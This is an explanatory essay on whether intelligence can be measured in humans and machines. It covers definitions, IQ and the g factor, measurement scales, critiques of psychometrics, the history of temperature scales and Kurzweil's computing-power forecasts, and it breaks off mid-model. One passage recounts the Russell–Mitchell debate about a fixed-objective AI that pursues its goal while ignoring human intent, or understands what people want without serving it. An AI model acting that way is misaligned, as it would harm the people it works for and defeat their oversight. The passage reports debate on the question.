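# Can intelligence be measured across humans and machines, and what does it mean to say that it is increasing?

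## What do people mean when they call a person or a machine intelligent?

Intelligence usually means whatever makes some people, animals and machines better than others at learning, reasoning and solving problems. Psychologists have tested it in people since the start of the twentieth century, and the best-known result is the IQ score. Since the 1950s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have worked on machines that do what people need intelligence to do, and they now compare their systems with one another and with people on long lists of tasks. People claim that machines are becoming more intelligent every year, that they will soon pass human intelligence, and that the intelligence of the world as a whole will multiply a billionfold. These claims are worded like statements about temperature or population, but whether they can be true in the same way depends on which of several different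 things "intelligence" refers to.

### The word in ordinary use

In ordinary speech, a teacher might call a six-year-old clever, a zoologist might call chimpanzees an intelligent species, and someone who has just lost to a chess program might call it smart. An astronomer might wonder whether there are intelligent civilisations around other stars.

The teacher compares the child with other six-year-olds, and mostly means how easily the child learns, since even a dull adult knows more. The zoologist compares whole species and leaves open whether a given chimpanzee is quick or slow. The chess player praises performance at one game by a program that may be able to do nothing else. The astronomer probably means a society that can build radio transmitters, whose members might individually be no brighter than our ancestors of ten thousand years ago. Melanie Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the Nature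 of Artificial General Intelligence*, observes that humans have raised their collective "effective intelligence" through computers, schools, libraries and the internet. That increase is real, but it is different from the ease of learning that the teacher mostly has in mind.

Philosophers disagree about what the everyday word means even when it applies only to people. Gilbert Ryle held in 1949 that doing a thing intelligently is doing it well, so there are as many kinds of intelligence as there are activities, and a boxer has a different kind from a surgeon. Michael Hand (2007) disagrees in *The concept of intelligence*, arguing that it makes sense to ask what a competent person is competent at, but it is strange to ask what an intelligent person is intelligent at. A skill that took years of drilling is no sign of intelligence, while a child's first clumsy attempts at calculus may be a striking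 one, and not knowing how to play chess does not make anyone stupid. Hand concludes that intelligence in the ordinary sense is an aptitude for becoming competent easily, particularly at activities that involve a lot of theory. A program that plays chess well is therefore intelligent at chess by Ryle's account but only competent by Hand's. The difference matters for machines because a test of a finished machine shows what it can do but usually shows very little about how easily it could learn something else.

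Ryle also doubted that anyone can sensibly ask *how much* intelligence a person has. Teaching notes from the University of the West Indies reproduce his comparison with British Railways. One can compare this year's punctuality, accident rates and timetables with last year's, or with the Belgians', but the results do not add up to a single amount of efficiency. The notes give a partial answer. "Quick" means the same thing for a marathon and a 100-metre dash, although the times are very different, and to add up quickness across races, one would first have to restate each time relative to what is normal for that distance. One could treat intelligent performances the same way, but one would have to say what is normal, and for whom.

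The same notes use the philosopher John Kleinig's distinction between two opposites of "intelligent". A pebble is *non-intelligent* because it isn't the kind of thing that can be intelligent or stupid, while a slow pupil is *unintelligent* because he is the right kind of thing but does badly. People who argue about machines often switch from one contrast to the other. The chapter *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* in the online book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* repeats an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. On a panel with Yudkowsky, Jaron Lanier argued that no machine could be intelligent, because it was just a machine. Yudkowsky asked whether that would still hold for a program that rewrote itself, built its own nanotechnology and flew to Alpha Centauri. Lanier was talking about what kind of thing a machine is and Yudkowsky about how well one might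 do, so both could be right. Somebody who is sure that no machine has a mind can still ask whether this year's machines do more than last year's, and claims that machines are *becoming* more intelligent are nearly always about how well they do.

### What the specialists mean

Hand calls a sense of a word technical when someone has deliberately varied its ordinary meaning to suit a theory or some political purpose. "Intelligence" has dozens of technical senses. In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* printed the views of fourteen leading investigators on what intelligence is. Most of them, according to EBSCO's summary, equated it with one or more particular abilities. Lewis Terman chose abstract thinking, others chose learning or adapting, and some included qualities that are hardly intellectual, such as perseverance. Sternberg and Detterman (1986) put the same question to twenty-four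 experts in *What Is Intelligence?*, where two of the contributors titled their chapters "Describing the Elephant" and "The Heffalump of Intelligence".

The largest collection, *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* by the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), lists 18 definitions from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They think the definitions disagree less than they seem to, because many express the same idea in different words. They may be right, but *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), the longer paper that builds on the collection, bases its own definition on ten that they selected for sharing a perspective, and then shows that most of the others fit with it if read generously. Some of the agreement therefore comes from how they selected and interpreted the definitions.

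At least five ideas in the collection would lead to different measurements.

One meaning of intelligence is **what varies between people on mental tests**. The psychologist Arthur Jensen held this view and saw intelligence as a general factor that runs through every type of performance. This is a claim about differences within a population, and it comes with an extensive system of tests.

Legg and Hutter write that "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, defined it similarly. Legg and Hutter's definition appeals to people who want to compare humans with machines because it mentions no species and no list of mental faculties. They have also given it a mathematical form.

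Intelligence can also mean **efficiency in learning new skills**. In the early debates, H. Woodrow defined it as "the capacity to acquire capacity", and the AI developer Peter Voss describes it as the ability to learn anything. Legg and Hutter point out that speed is essential. A person who can do a task immediately may have done it before, and a machine that succeeds after trying a vast number of possibilities may need hardly any intelligence. Intelligence in this sense depends on how fast the learner adapts, given the difficulty of the problem.

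Dictionaries tend to add **understanding**. Longman's defines intelligence as the ability to "learn, understand, and think about things". Few AI researchers in the collection include understanding in their definitions, and Legg and Hutter treat it as a means to success, and so as something their formula already covers. Mitchell, by contrast, reports that most people who study cognition regard intelligence as a complex mixture of general and specialised capabilities rather than a quantity on a single scale, and she considers insight into other people's intentions an important part of that mixture.

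The last meaning is **total mental capacity**. V. A. C. Henmon wrote in 1921 of "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed". Legg and Hutter ask whether a library or the internet would then be intelligent. Their objection is fair when applied to a clever child but much weaker when applied to a civilisation. Anyone who says that the *world's* intelligence will grow a billionfold must have something like total capacity in mind, because a world total requires a quantity that can be added across people and machines. Test scores can't be added this way, since two people with IQs of 100 are not equivalent to one person with an IQ of 200.

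These ideas give conflicting answers about whether a bright ten-year-old is more intelligent than an average adult. The child scores higher on a test that compares people with others of their own age, and may well learn a new language faster. The adult knows more and gets more done in more situations. Psychologists find the same split within their own tests and, following Raymond Cattell, distinguish *fluid* intelligence, a flexible ability to deal with new problems, from *crystallised* intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person has built up. If the answers can conflict this much for two humans, we should expect them to conflict more for a human and a machine.

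Some critics also think the word "intelligence" is used too broadly. Howard Gardner proposed separate musical, bodily and interpersonal intelligences, among others. *The Search for the Elusive Basic Processes Underlying Human Intelligence*, a review in the *Journal of Intelligence*, reports the objection that theories as broad as his are really about skills or aptitudes. This disagreement is about how to use a word, so facts about dancers or composers can't settle it, but being called intelligent carries a lot of prestige.

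### IQ, the g factor and what the tests test

The French psychologist Alfred Binet built the first modern intelligence test in 1905. It had thirty short tasks, such as naming parts of the body, comparing weights and remembering digits, and Binet scored each child against others of the same age. Stern later turned the result into an intelligence quotient, or IQ. He took the age at which a typical child does equally well, divided it by the tested child's real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Psychologists have since dropped this method, which never made sense for adults. A modern IQ reflects a person's rank on a test within a reference population. Testers convert raw scores to a bell curve with an average of 100 and, commonly in the United States, a standard deviation of 15. On that curve, a score of 115 is above about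 84 percent of the population and 130 is above about 98 percent.

Behind the single number is a finding that surprised people at first. Those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Charles Spearman took this as evidence of a general ability, and the *g factor* is the statistical factor that summarises the tendency. In the simplest version, a person's score on test *i* is

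*xᵢ = aᵢ·g + sᵢ*

where *g* is the person's standing on the common factor, *aᵢ* states how strongly that test depends on it, and *sᵢ* is whatever is special to the test. If all the quantities are on a standard scale and the special parts are unrelated to one another and to *g*, the correlation between two tests is just *aᵢ* times *aⱼ*. A vocabulary test that depends on *g* with strength 0.8 and a puzzle test with strength 0.7 will correlate at 0.56. Add up many tests and the special parts tend to cancel, which leaves a total that mostly reflects *g*.

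The formula shows that *g* describes how people differ. A population of identical geniuses would have no *g* factor, because there would be no differences to correlate. For the same reason, no one could extract a *g* from a single machine.

In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test." Testers had found that people's scores were stable, that different tests ranked people in roughly the same order, and that children mostly kept their rank as they grew. From this, Boring argued in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that measurable intelligence must at the start be the capacity to do well in an intelligence test. He called this definition narrow, thought the ordinary meaning much broader, and wished that psychologists had picked another term. He meant the definition to hold only until further observation allowed them to extend it. People usually quote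 the sentence out of this context, as a joke or a scandal, and Sternberg and Kaufman, in *Human Abilities*, call the definition empty and circular.

Boring had a practical reason, too. Army testers had alarmed the public by announcing that the average American adult had a "mental age" of about fourteen. Boring replied that only the measured factor stops growing in adolescence, while skill and knowledge continue to accumulate. He compared intelligence to power in physics, the amount of work one can do in a given time, and special abilities to the machines that use that power. The army had competent surgeons who scored low on its tests, though they had reached their skill later than others might have.

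Boring's definition rules out the possibility that the tests are wrong. Many people think that IQ tests are not a good measure of intelligence. That view may be mistaken, but it is not nonsense, and Hand points out that it would be under Boring's definition. The definition also gives no reason to choose one test over another for subjects on which the tests have not been tried, such as a crow or a computer. If somebody writes a new test for machines and calls it an intelligence test, the definition gives no reason to think it measures the same thing as the old one.

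Most psychologists treat intelligence as a *construct*, a property that nobody observes directly and that researchers infer from performance. A test score is a *proxy*, something measurable that people use in place of the property they care about. In *The Mystery of the "A" Men*, Walter Lippmann (1922) warned in the *New Republic* that an intelligence test is not like a foot rule, even though it produces numbers. He argued that people had learned to isolate length and weight, whether in soldiers or in bricks, but that nobody had isolated intelligence in that way.

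A proxy can still be useful. Binet's scores predicted how children would do at school, and modern tests predict academic performance well, so they capture something beyond a knack for tests. But the evidence that a proxy works comes from a particular population and may not apply to others. Legg and Hutter mention that some human tests include memory and arithmetic tasks that are trivial for a computer. Among people, the ability to remember a long string of digits correlates with other mental abilities, but a pocket calculator can store the digits without having those other abilities. Attempts to find a better measure can also go badly wrong. Legg and Hutter remark that if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

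### Two arguments that turn on the word

In February 2021 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, debated Mitchell on the Munk Debates podcast. The motion was that the quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks of the age (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates*, 2021). Russell argued for it with the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. A system with a fixed objective, such as maximizing clicks on a web page, has no reason to take into account anything the objective leaves out. Mitchell found the extreme version of this scenario incoherent. A machine that used up all the energy in the universe to complete a simple errand would lack common sense that any human has, she said, so it would be a mistake to call it superhumanly intelligent.

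By intelligence, Russell meant the power to bring about a wide variety of goals, good or bad, while Mitchell meant something that includes grasping what people mean by an incomplete instruction and acting accordingly. The machine with the errand is highly intelligent in Russell's sense but falls short in Mitchell's. Russell and Mitchell could have agreed on that description and then asked whether anybody is likely to build such a machine.

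Russell and Mitchell would still have disagreed about more than the meaning of a word. Evidence could bear on these other disagreements, though not on whether the machine "is intelligent". One is about timing. According to a summary by the Computing Community Consortium, Mitchell said that researchers were far from building a superintelligence, which no definition can confirm or refute. Another is about how minds work. In her 2024 article, Mitchell claims that greater intelligence is precisely what gives people better insight into others' intentions and the effects of their own actions, and lets them adjust. If that holds for machines, a machine with the kind of power Russell describes will tend to have the kind of sense Mitchell describes as well. But a machine could understand what people want without wanting to give it to them, just as a good swindler understands his victims. Mitchell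 can answer that human goals grow out of innate needs and a social world, and that the machine with one fixed goal is a thought experiment.

A similar dispute arose in December 2025 over whether human intelligence is general. *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, published in *Scientific American*, explains that the phrase "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, was taken up in the late 1990s and early 2000s by computer scientists who disliked the narrowing of their field to projects such as the chess machine Deep Blue. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, declared that general intelligence does not exist. He said that humans are specialists who think they are generalists, and that their poor chess proves it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing "general" with "universal", as The Decoder reported in *Yann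 LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. By "general" Hassabis meant an architecture that could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he found it remarkable that humans had invented chess. Neither man denied that people play chess worse than computers, but LeCun was judging people by what they can do, while Hassabis was judging them by what they could learn.

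### Whether a loose word is good enough

One response is to give up the word. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a polemical post on an investment firm's blog, Keith Adams (2026) complains that nothing in mathematics or computer science corresponds to intelligence in a way that would let anyone prove theorems about it or compute its limits. He prefers *hardness*, which has an exact meaning. For some problems, such as finding values that make a long logical formula true, anyone can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Most experts believe no such method exists, though they have no proof. Adams wants arguments about the limits of AI to rest on results about hardness, since they apply to every solver, however smart.

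The claim about theorems is too strong if taken literally. Hutter defined an ordering of agents by intelligence and proved that a certain idealised agent ranks highest, and his and Legg's measure derives from that work. But *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), which proposes a rival way of comparing agents, gives Adams some support. It expresses doubt that anyone will prove interesting structural properties of Legg and Hutter's measure, because such a result would either depend on arbitrary choices in the definition or be too weak to matter. Hardness cannot replace "intelligence" as people use the word, because it classifies problems without ranking the solvers. A machine can plan delivery routes better than every human dispatcher without finding the perfect route in every case.

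In *Intelligence: Pre-Theory and Post-Theory*, Flynn (2014), a psychologist who studied the rise of IQ scores over time, argues that researchers should start with a broad concept of intelligence and leave the exact concept for a successful theory to supply. Astronomers, for example, began by asking how heavenly bodies affect one another's movements, and Descartes, Newton and Einstein each gave that influence a precise but incompatible meaning. If everyone had accepted Newton's attraction across space as the definition of the subject, they would have ruled out Einstein's curved space in advance. Flynn accuses Jensen of making this mistake with *g*. Jensen dismissed the historical rise in IQ scores as hollow because it did not line up with *g*, instead of asking what had improved. Flynn thinks it is better to start with something like "solving problems of cognitive complexity" and let theories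 compete.

Flynn is right about how research starts, but he acknowledges that his defence has a limit, because a concept needs a theory to make it quantifiable. Before Newton, an astronomer could ask whether the planets influence one another but could not have said that one pulled twice as hard as another. Mitchell quotes a prediction that machines will become "thousands or millions of times more intelligent than we are". Anyone who makes such a prediction is doing arithmetic with a concept that no theory has yet made quantifiable.

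*Facing the Intelligence Explosion* advises people to stop using the word "intelligence" when it causes trouble and describe what they mean instead, as players do in the party game Taboo. For example, two people may disagree about whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it because one means vibrations in the air and the other means an experience in somebody's head. Once they say so, they have nothing left to dispute. The book applies this advice to intelligence, starting from Legg and Hutter's definition of it as the ability to achieve goals. It objects that someone given ten billion dollars could achieve many more goals, but nobody would call them more intelligent. It therefore divides the ability by the resources used and arrives at "efficient cross-domain optimization". The book says this definition need not match anyone's intuitions about the word, but its objection to Legg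 and Hutter's definition relies on such an intuition. The new definition is also no easier to measure than the old one until someone specifies how to count optimisation and what units to use for resources.

The advice is still good because anyone who follows it has to choose a meaning. A person who says that machines are becoming more intelligent might mean that new systems can finish longer tasks, as measured by the time a skilled worker needs, or that they learn an unfamiliar game in fewer tries. The person might also mean that the systems are better at telling what a user has in mind, or that more of them are running on faster chips. Each claim needs its own evidence. If a company doubles its stock of chips, for example, that supports only the last claim.

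## What would "more intelligent" and "twice as intelligent" have to mean?

After choosing a meaning for "intelligence", we still have to ask how numbers can represent it. Calling one thing "more intelligent" than another requires only a way to put them in order, but calling it "twice as intelligent" requires much more. The standard account of what it requires came out of a dispute about measuring loudness.

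In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science set up a committee to decide whether human sensation can be measured. Its nineteen members argued for years and never agreed. One insisted that a law relating sensation to stimulus is meaningless until someone says what it means to add one sensation to another. Their test case was a loudness scale that the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped to devise. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, answered that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how far one can change the numbers before they no longer serve their purpose.

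The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, according to which scratches which. Any other ten numbers in the same order would work as well. Topaz would still rank above quartz, but the step between the top two minerals might no longer equal the step between the bottom two. Equal steps on the scale therefore need not mean equal differences in hardness. Stevens called this kind of scale *ordinal*.

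Celsius temperature is an *interval* scale, which can be relabelled in fewer ways. The acceptable relabellings multiply by a positive number and then add a constant, as when one converts to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. If one morning warms from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius and the next from 10 to 15, the first rise is twice the second, and it still is in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 18 and 9 degrees. Ratios of the temperatures themselves change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* warns against thinking that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is twice as hot as one at 30, and in Fahrenheit the same objects are at 140 and 86.

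Length is measured on a *ratio* scale, which means that only the choice of unit is arbitrary. Converting inches to centimetres multiplies every length by 2.54, so zero stays at zero, and a plank that is twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres.

A numerical claim about a property is meaningful only if every allowed relabelling preserves it. Stevens used this rule to decide which statistics suit which scale. He wrote that averages are strictly not allowed on an ordinal scale, but that psychologists who computed them often got fruitful results. Some statisticians think even this lenient approach gives the scale types too much authority. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using these types as a guide for statistical software. Even if analysts may average whatever seems useful, one can still ask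 whether a claim about doubling describes the world or only the labels.

### Four systems and one test

Suppose four successive AI systems score 10, 20, 40 and 80 on a test, and we know only that a higher score indicates more intelligence. The scale is then ordinal, so every row of this table represents the systems' intelligence equally well.

| Labels | System A | System B | System C | System D | How progress looks |
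|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | Doubles each time |
| Logarithm of the score | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | Rises in equal steps |
| 100 − 1,000/score | 0 | 50 | 75 | 87.5 | Levels off below 100 |
| Square of the score | 100 | 400 | 1,600 | 6,400 | Quadruples each time |

Every row has the same systems in the same order. Yet someone who graphs the first row would conclude that intelligence is growing exponentially, and someone who graphs the third would conclude that progress is running out. If the scale is only ordinal, it supports neither conclusion, so sceptics who point to a flattening curve need a better scale as much as enthusiasts who point to a steep one.

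Test-writers often relabel scores without meaning to. If they add a hundred easy questions that all four systems get right, scores of 10, 20, 40 and 80 become 110, 120, 140 and 180. The rise from the lowest score to the highest is then 64 percent instead of eightfold.

The original scores may well be counts of correct answers, which have a ratio scale. If so, System D answered eight times as many questions correctly as System A, but it doesn't follow that System D is eight times as intelligent. Similarly, if one system can finish tasks that take a skilled person two hours and another can finish only one-hour tasks, the first can handle tasks that are twice as long, but this doesn't show that it is twice as intelligent.

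An interval scale would let us say that progress was accelerating, but not that intelligence had doubled. The gains in the first row are 10, 20 and 40, and each gain would still be twice the last under every allowed relabelling. But adding 1,000 to every score would also be allowed, and it would turn scores of 10 and 20 into 1,010 and 1,020, so the second would no longer be twice the first.

### What an IQ can say

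A modern IQ score only restates a person's rank as a position on a bell curve, so in effect it records how rare a performance is. According to the table in *Visualising brightness*, one person in 31,560 scores 160 or more, and one in 8.3 billion scores 195 or more. The highest-ranking person among the eight billion now alive would therefore score near 195. Warne calculates in *What Does an IQ of 200 Mean?* that a score of 200 would belong to one person in 76 billion, which is about nine times the number of people alive.

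Even these figures come from the curve, not from counting people. Warne, chief scientist at a company that sells an IQ test, reports that only 16 of the 2,200 children in the reference sample for the WISC-V test scored 150 or higher on any of its composite scores. Past 150 or 160, the sample has too few people to place anyone precisely.

An IQ of 1,000 would lie sixty standard deviations above the average. Under the bell curve, the odds of such a score are one in a number with 784 digits, and no population could be large enough to include it. A more practical obstacle is that nobody can score 500 however many questions they get right, as the AI researcher Julian Togelius points out in *Analogies for thinking about intelligence as a quantity* (2023). A machine that answers every question correctly gets the top score and ties with every other machine that does the same.

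Having twice the IQ doesn't mean being twice as intelligent either, because the ratio between two scores depends on the scale testers chose. They set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. If they had chosen 500 and 100 instead, people with IQs of 70 and 140 would score 300 and 767, and the higher score would be about 2.6 times the lower one rather than twice it.

The older IQ divided mental age by real age, so a score of 200 meant a mental age twice the real age. Warne describes a girl known as J, who scored 200 when the psychologist Leta Hollingworth tested her within days of her tenth birthday and found a mental age of 20. But typical forty-year-olds don't have double the ability of typical twenty-year-olds, so doubling mental age doesn't double ability.

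It is less clear whether even the *differences* between IQs mean anything. The step from 100 to 115 equals the step from 145 to 160 because testers stretch the raw scores to fit a bell curve, and another curve would space them differently. Stevens himself seems to have hesitated over this. His 1959 table, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw scores as ordinal and "Standard scores(?)" as interval. In 1946 he had written that intelligence scales are ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales, and that nobody needs to define zero intelligence. He was right that we can compare people without a zero, but we do need one to say that something is twice as intelligent as something else.

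### Is there an amount to measure?

IQ might still be a crude measure of something that really does come in amounts, but the Australian psychologist Joel Michell thinks no one is justified in assuming so. In *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (2000), he argued that the science of mental testing rests on the hypothesis that some mental attributes are quantities, and that no one has ever critically tested this hypothesis. He calls the field pathological because he thinks its members also ignore the fact that they haven't tested it.

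To be a quantity, an attribute needs more than an order from less to more. Michell (1997) explains that magnitudes of a quantity stand in ratios to one another that real numbers can express. The mathematician Otto Hölder set out in 1901 what this requires. For any two unequal lengths, for instance, a third length makes up the difference, and two lengths add up to the same total whichever comes first. An order alone does not guarantee these properties. A colonel outranks a major, for example, but no amount of rank makes up the difference between them.

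Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, asks what would make one problem require exactly twice the ability that another requires. Theories such as Piaget's give reasons why one problem should be harder than another, but according to Michell, no theory says what would make it require twice the ability. He thinks psychologists went on measuring ability anyway because they wanted the prestige of physics and, later, research grants. Stevens also made it easy for them by defining measurement as the assignment of numerals according to rules, a definition that any consistent rule satisfies. That may all be true, but psychologists' motives for believing that ability can be measured don't show that the belief is false.

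Alfred Binet, who invented the tests, apparently shared some of the doubt. Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, cites a comment in which Binet denied that his scale measured intelligence and claimed only that it classified children within a hierarchy of intellectual qualities.

### Replies from the psychometricians

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, accept part of the charge. Much psychological research simply adds up correct answers and declares the total a measurement, and they agree that Michell is right to question this. But they deny that it describes *item response theory*, which models a person's chance of getting each separate question right. In the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch's version, that chance is

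*P = a / (a + d)*

where *a* is the person's ability and *d* the difficulty of the question. When the two are equal the chance is one half. If ability is twice the difficulty it is two thirds, and if ability is four times the difficulty it is four fifths. The odds of success are *a* to *d*, so doubling someone's ability doubles their odds on every question in the test.

This is a serious candidate for what "twice as able" could mean, and the data can refute it. If the odds double on one question but triple on another, the model fails, and Borsboom and Mellenbergh say that psychometricians regularly reject such models for bad fit. But the formula works equally well with the logarithm of ability in place of ability, and psychometricians usually write it that way. Doubling then means adding a fixed amount, about 0.69, and the scale has no true zero. The doubled odds are a fact about people's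 answers, but calling them doubled *ability* is a choice of labels, as it was with the four AI systems. Michell quotes the psychometrician Susan Embretson's admission that for attributes like these "there is no natural metric".

A good fit also supports several assumptions at once: that the questions depend on a single ability, that the curve has the right shape, and that the ability is a quantity. Borsboom and Mellenbergh say that no science tests its hypotheses one at a time. Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, replied that his charge was against psychometricians, not their models. Four years later he added that test-makers throw out questions that spoil the fit, and that with enough effort they can build a test to fit almost any model.

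Michell also finds it odd that Rasch's model gets its distances from how often people slip up on questions they should manage. In a perfect experiment, with no disturbance, people would always solve the questions within their ability and always fail the rest. The results would then only put people and questions in order, and the distances would disappear. He compares this to an astronomer who sees planets around a star only while there is haze in the way.

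Psychometricians could reply that the comparison may be unfair, because the unevenness could be part of how people think rather than something that obscures it.

 Someone who takes that line owes a theory of the unevenness, though, and psychologists don't yet have one that gives the distances a meaning.

Another reply comes from *conjoint measurement*, which Duncan Luce and John Tukey introduced in 1964. It answers the committee member who wanted to know how to add sensations, because it can detect addition in something that nobody can lay end to end. Suppose that a person's chance of solving a question rises with the sum of two things, the person's ability (*a*) and the question's easiness (*e*). Take three people and three questions, and suppose we observe that

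- person 2 does at least as well on question 1 as person 1 does on question 2, so *a₂ + e₁ ≥ a₁ + e₂*
- person 3 does at least as well on question 2 as person 2 does on question 3, so *a₃ + e₂ ≥ a₂ + e₃*

Adding the two lines cancels *a₂* and *e₂*, leaving *a₃ + e₁ ≥ a₁ + e₃*. Person 3 must therefore do at least as well on question 1 as person 1 does on question 3. If person 3 does worse, no numbers for ability and easiness can have sums that match the order of the results, so we can refute the claim that ability and easiness add by observing order alone.

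The handbook chapter *Representational Measurement Theory* agrees with the old critics that the classical models from physics mostly don't suit psychology, but rejects their conclusion that sound psychological measurement is therefore impossible. But the method helps Michell as much as his opponents. It shows that his question has an empirical answer, and Shalizi observes in a review of Michell's work that psychologists have conspicuously failed to look for it.

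Borsboom and Mellenbergh regard Rasch's model as a version of conjoint measurement that allows for error, and they don't think an ability has to pass the cancellation test to be real. A badly written question might lead the brightest people to look for a more complicated answer than the tester had in mind. Such a question could break the additive pattern and still carry information about intelligence. This is a reasonable defence of the idea that intelligence exists, but it doesn't give "twice as intelligent" a meaning.

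### How temperature got its zero

The most hopeful reply comes from the history of temperature, which also began as a mere ordering. Early instruments showed only that one thing was hotter than another, and their makers set the numbers using whatever seemed to stay at a steady temperature. Lecture slides from NYU list melting butter, deep caves, blood heat and the cellars of the Paris Observatory as reference points. Sherry's *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* traces how temperature went from a qualitative concept to a quantitative one, through the work of Joseph Black around 1760, and offers this history as a model for mental attributes.

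Making temperature measurable took a lot of work. Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* summarises the philosopher Hasok Chang's account. In the 1770s, even the best thermometers gave readings for the boiling point of water that differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, which then reached 112.2 degrees Celsius before it boiled explosively. Even after physicists had agreed on the freezing and boiling points, mercury and alcohol thermometers gave different readings in between. To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, physicists would already have needed a thermometer they could trust.

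Henri Victor Regnault avoided this problem in the nineteenth century by testing only whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by more than 5 degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within about 0.3 degrees. This showed that air thermometers were more consistent, but didn't prove that their readings were correct.

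Physicists had meanwhile been estimating the lowest possible temperature from how the pressure of air falls as it cools. NIST, the American standards institute, puts their estimates between −240 and −273 degrees Celsius. But in 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, still described the scale in use as "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference" in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale*. He proposed a scale on which a unit of heat moving down one degree would produce the same amount of work in an ideal engine, wherever on the scale that degree was. This scale did not depend on any particular substance, but it had no usable zero, because −273 degrees on the air thermometer was infinitely far down it.

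In 1854 Thomson tried another definition, in which the ratio of two temperatures is the ratio of the heat that an ideal engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other. The modern kelvin scale, on which 60 degrees Celsius is about 10 percent hotter than 30, descends from this definition. In modern terms, Thomson's first scale is essentially the logarithm of his second. So for a time physicists could also have chosen the relabelling that turned doubling into equal steps for the four AI systems. The second scale's advantage was that it fitted the laws of heat and gases more simply. A physicist who says "twice as hot" is predicting that an ideal engine running between the two temperatures will give out to the colder side half the heat it takes in from the hotter.

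The precedent shows that Michell's objection needn't be permanent, though not that every order ends up as a ratio scale. People can start with an order, work for a century or two with instruments they can't fully justify, and end with a ratio scale. Akbay, in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, argues that research on intelligence has been circular, with psychologists defining, measuring and explaining intelligence in terms that only refine one another. He calls this "degenerate bootstrapping". This seems harsh, since the tests predict things outside themselves, such as school results. But these correlations show only that higher scorers tend to do better. Psychology doesn't yet have anything that gives "twice as intelligent" a meaning, as the heat engine did for "twice as hot".

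### How far an order will go

Many questions about intelligence can be answered with only a ranking. An employer choosing between two candidates, or a company choosing between two AI models, needs to know only which is better. A ranking is also enough to say that this year's best system beats last year's, or that a machine has overtaken every human at a given kind of task. The claim that machines will pass human intelligence also requires only a ranking, but it assumes that people and machines can be ranked together, which is doubtful if each is better at different things.

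Saying that the gap between machines and people is halving, or that progress is speeding up, requires a scale with equal intervals. Sometimes one can avoid this requirement by counting something else. If a new system took the lead once a year in one period and every two months in the next, the lead is changing hands faster, because time is measured in equal intervals. But each new leader might be only slightly better than the one before.

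Being able to rank things by intelligence doesn't guarantee that anything could rank above the current top. Togelius compares intelligence with funniness. People roughly agree about which jokes are funnier, and might give the best one they have heard a 10, but it's hard to imagine a joke that would deserve 100. He doesn't claim that intelligence is like this, only that people who treat it as something like mass have given no reason to. Forecasts of intelligence a thousand or a billion times greater than ours need a scale with a true zero, and forecasters usually get one by counting something else that has a true zero. Ray Kurzweil counted calculations per second.

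## How did Kurzweil turn computing power into a measure of intelligence?

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and software engineer, has been forecasting since the 1980s that machines will overtake human thought. He measures computing power in calculations, which suit his forecasts because a machine that is off does none and two identical machines do twice as many as one. In 2005 he used them to predict that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today". The arithmetic behind this prediction can be checked by hand, given his sources for the price of computing and the computing power of a brain.

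### From Moore's law to calculations per dollar

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling at flat or falling cost, as The New Republic's *The Prophet* recounts. In the usual version of *Moore's law*, which Kurzweil dates to the mid-1970s, the number doubles every two years. It is a description of what chip-makers have achieved with one technology rather than a law of nature. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) expected it to end by 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide.

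Kurzweil therefore tracked a more general measure, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, adjusted for inflation. He plotted this for 49 machines, from early electromechanical calculators to the personal computers of his day. By his figures, it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, then every two years until 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling every year. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Progress with each one slowed near its limits, and then the next took over. He expected three-dimensional circuits to take over when flat chips ran out of room.

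To explain why the doublings speed up, Kurzweil gives a small model in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Let *V* be the computing speed that a dollar buys and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge, and that faster machines add to knowledge in proportion to their speed:

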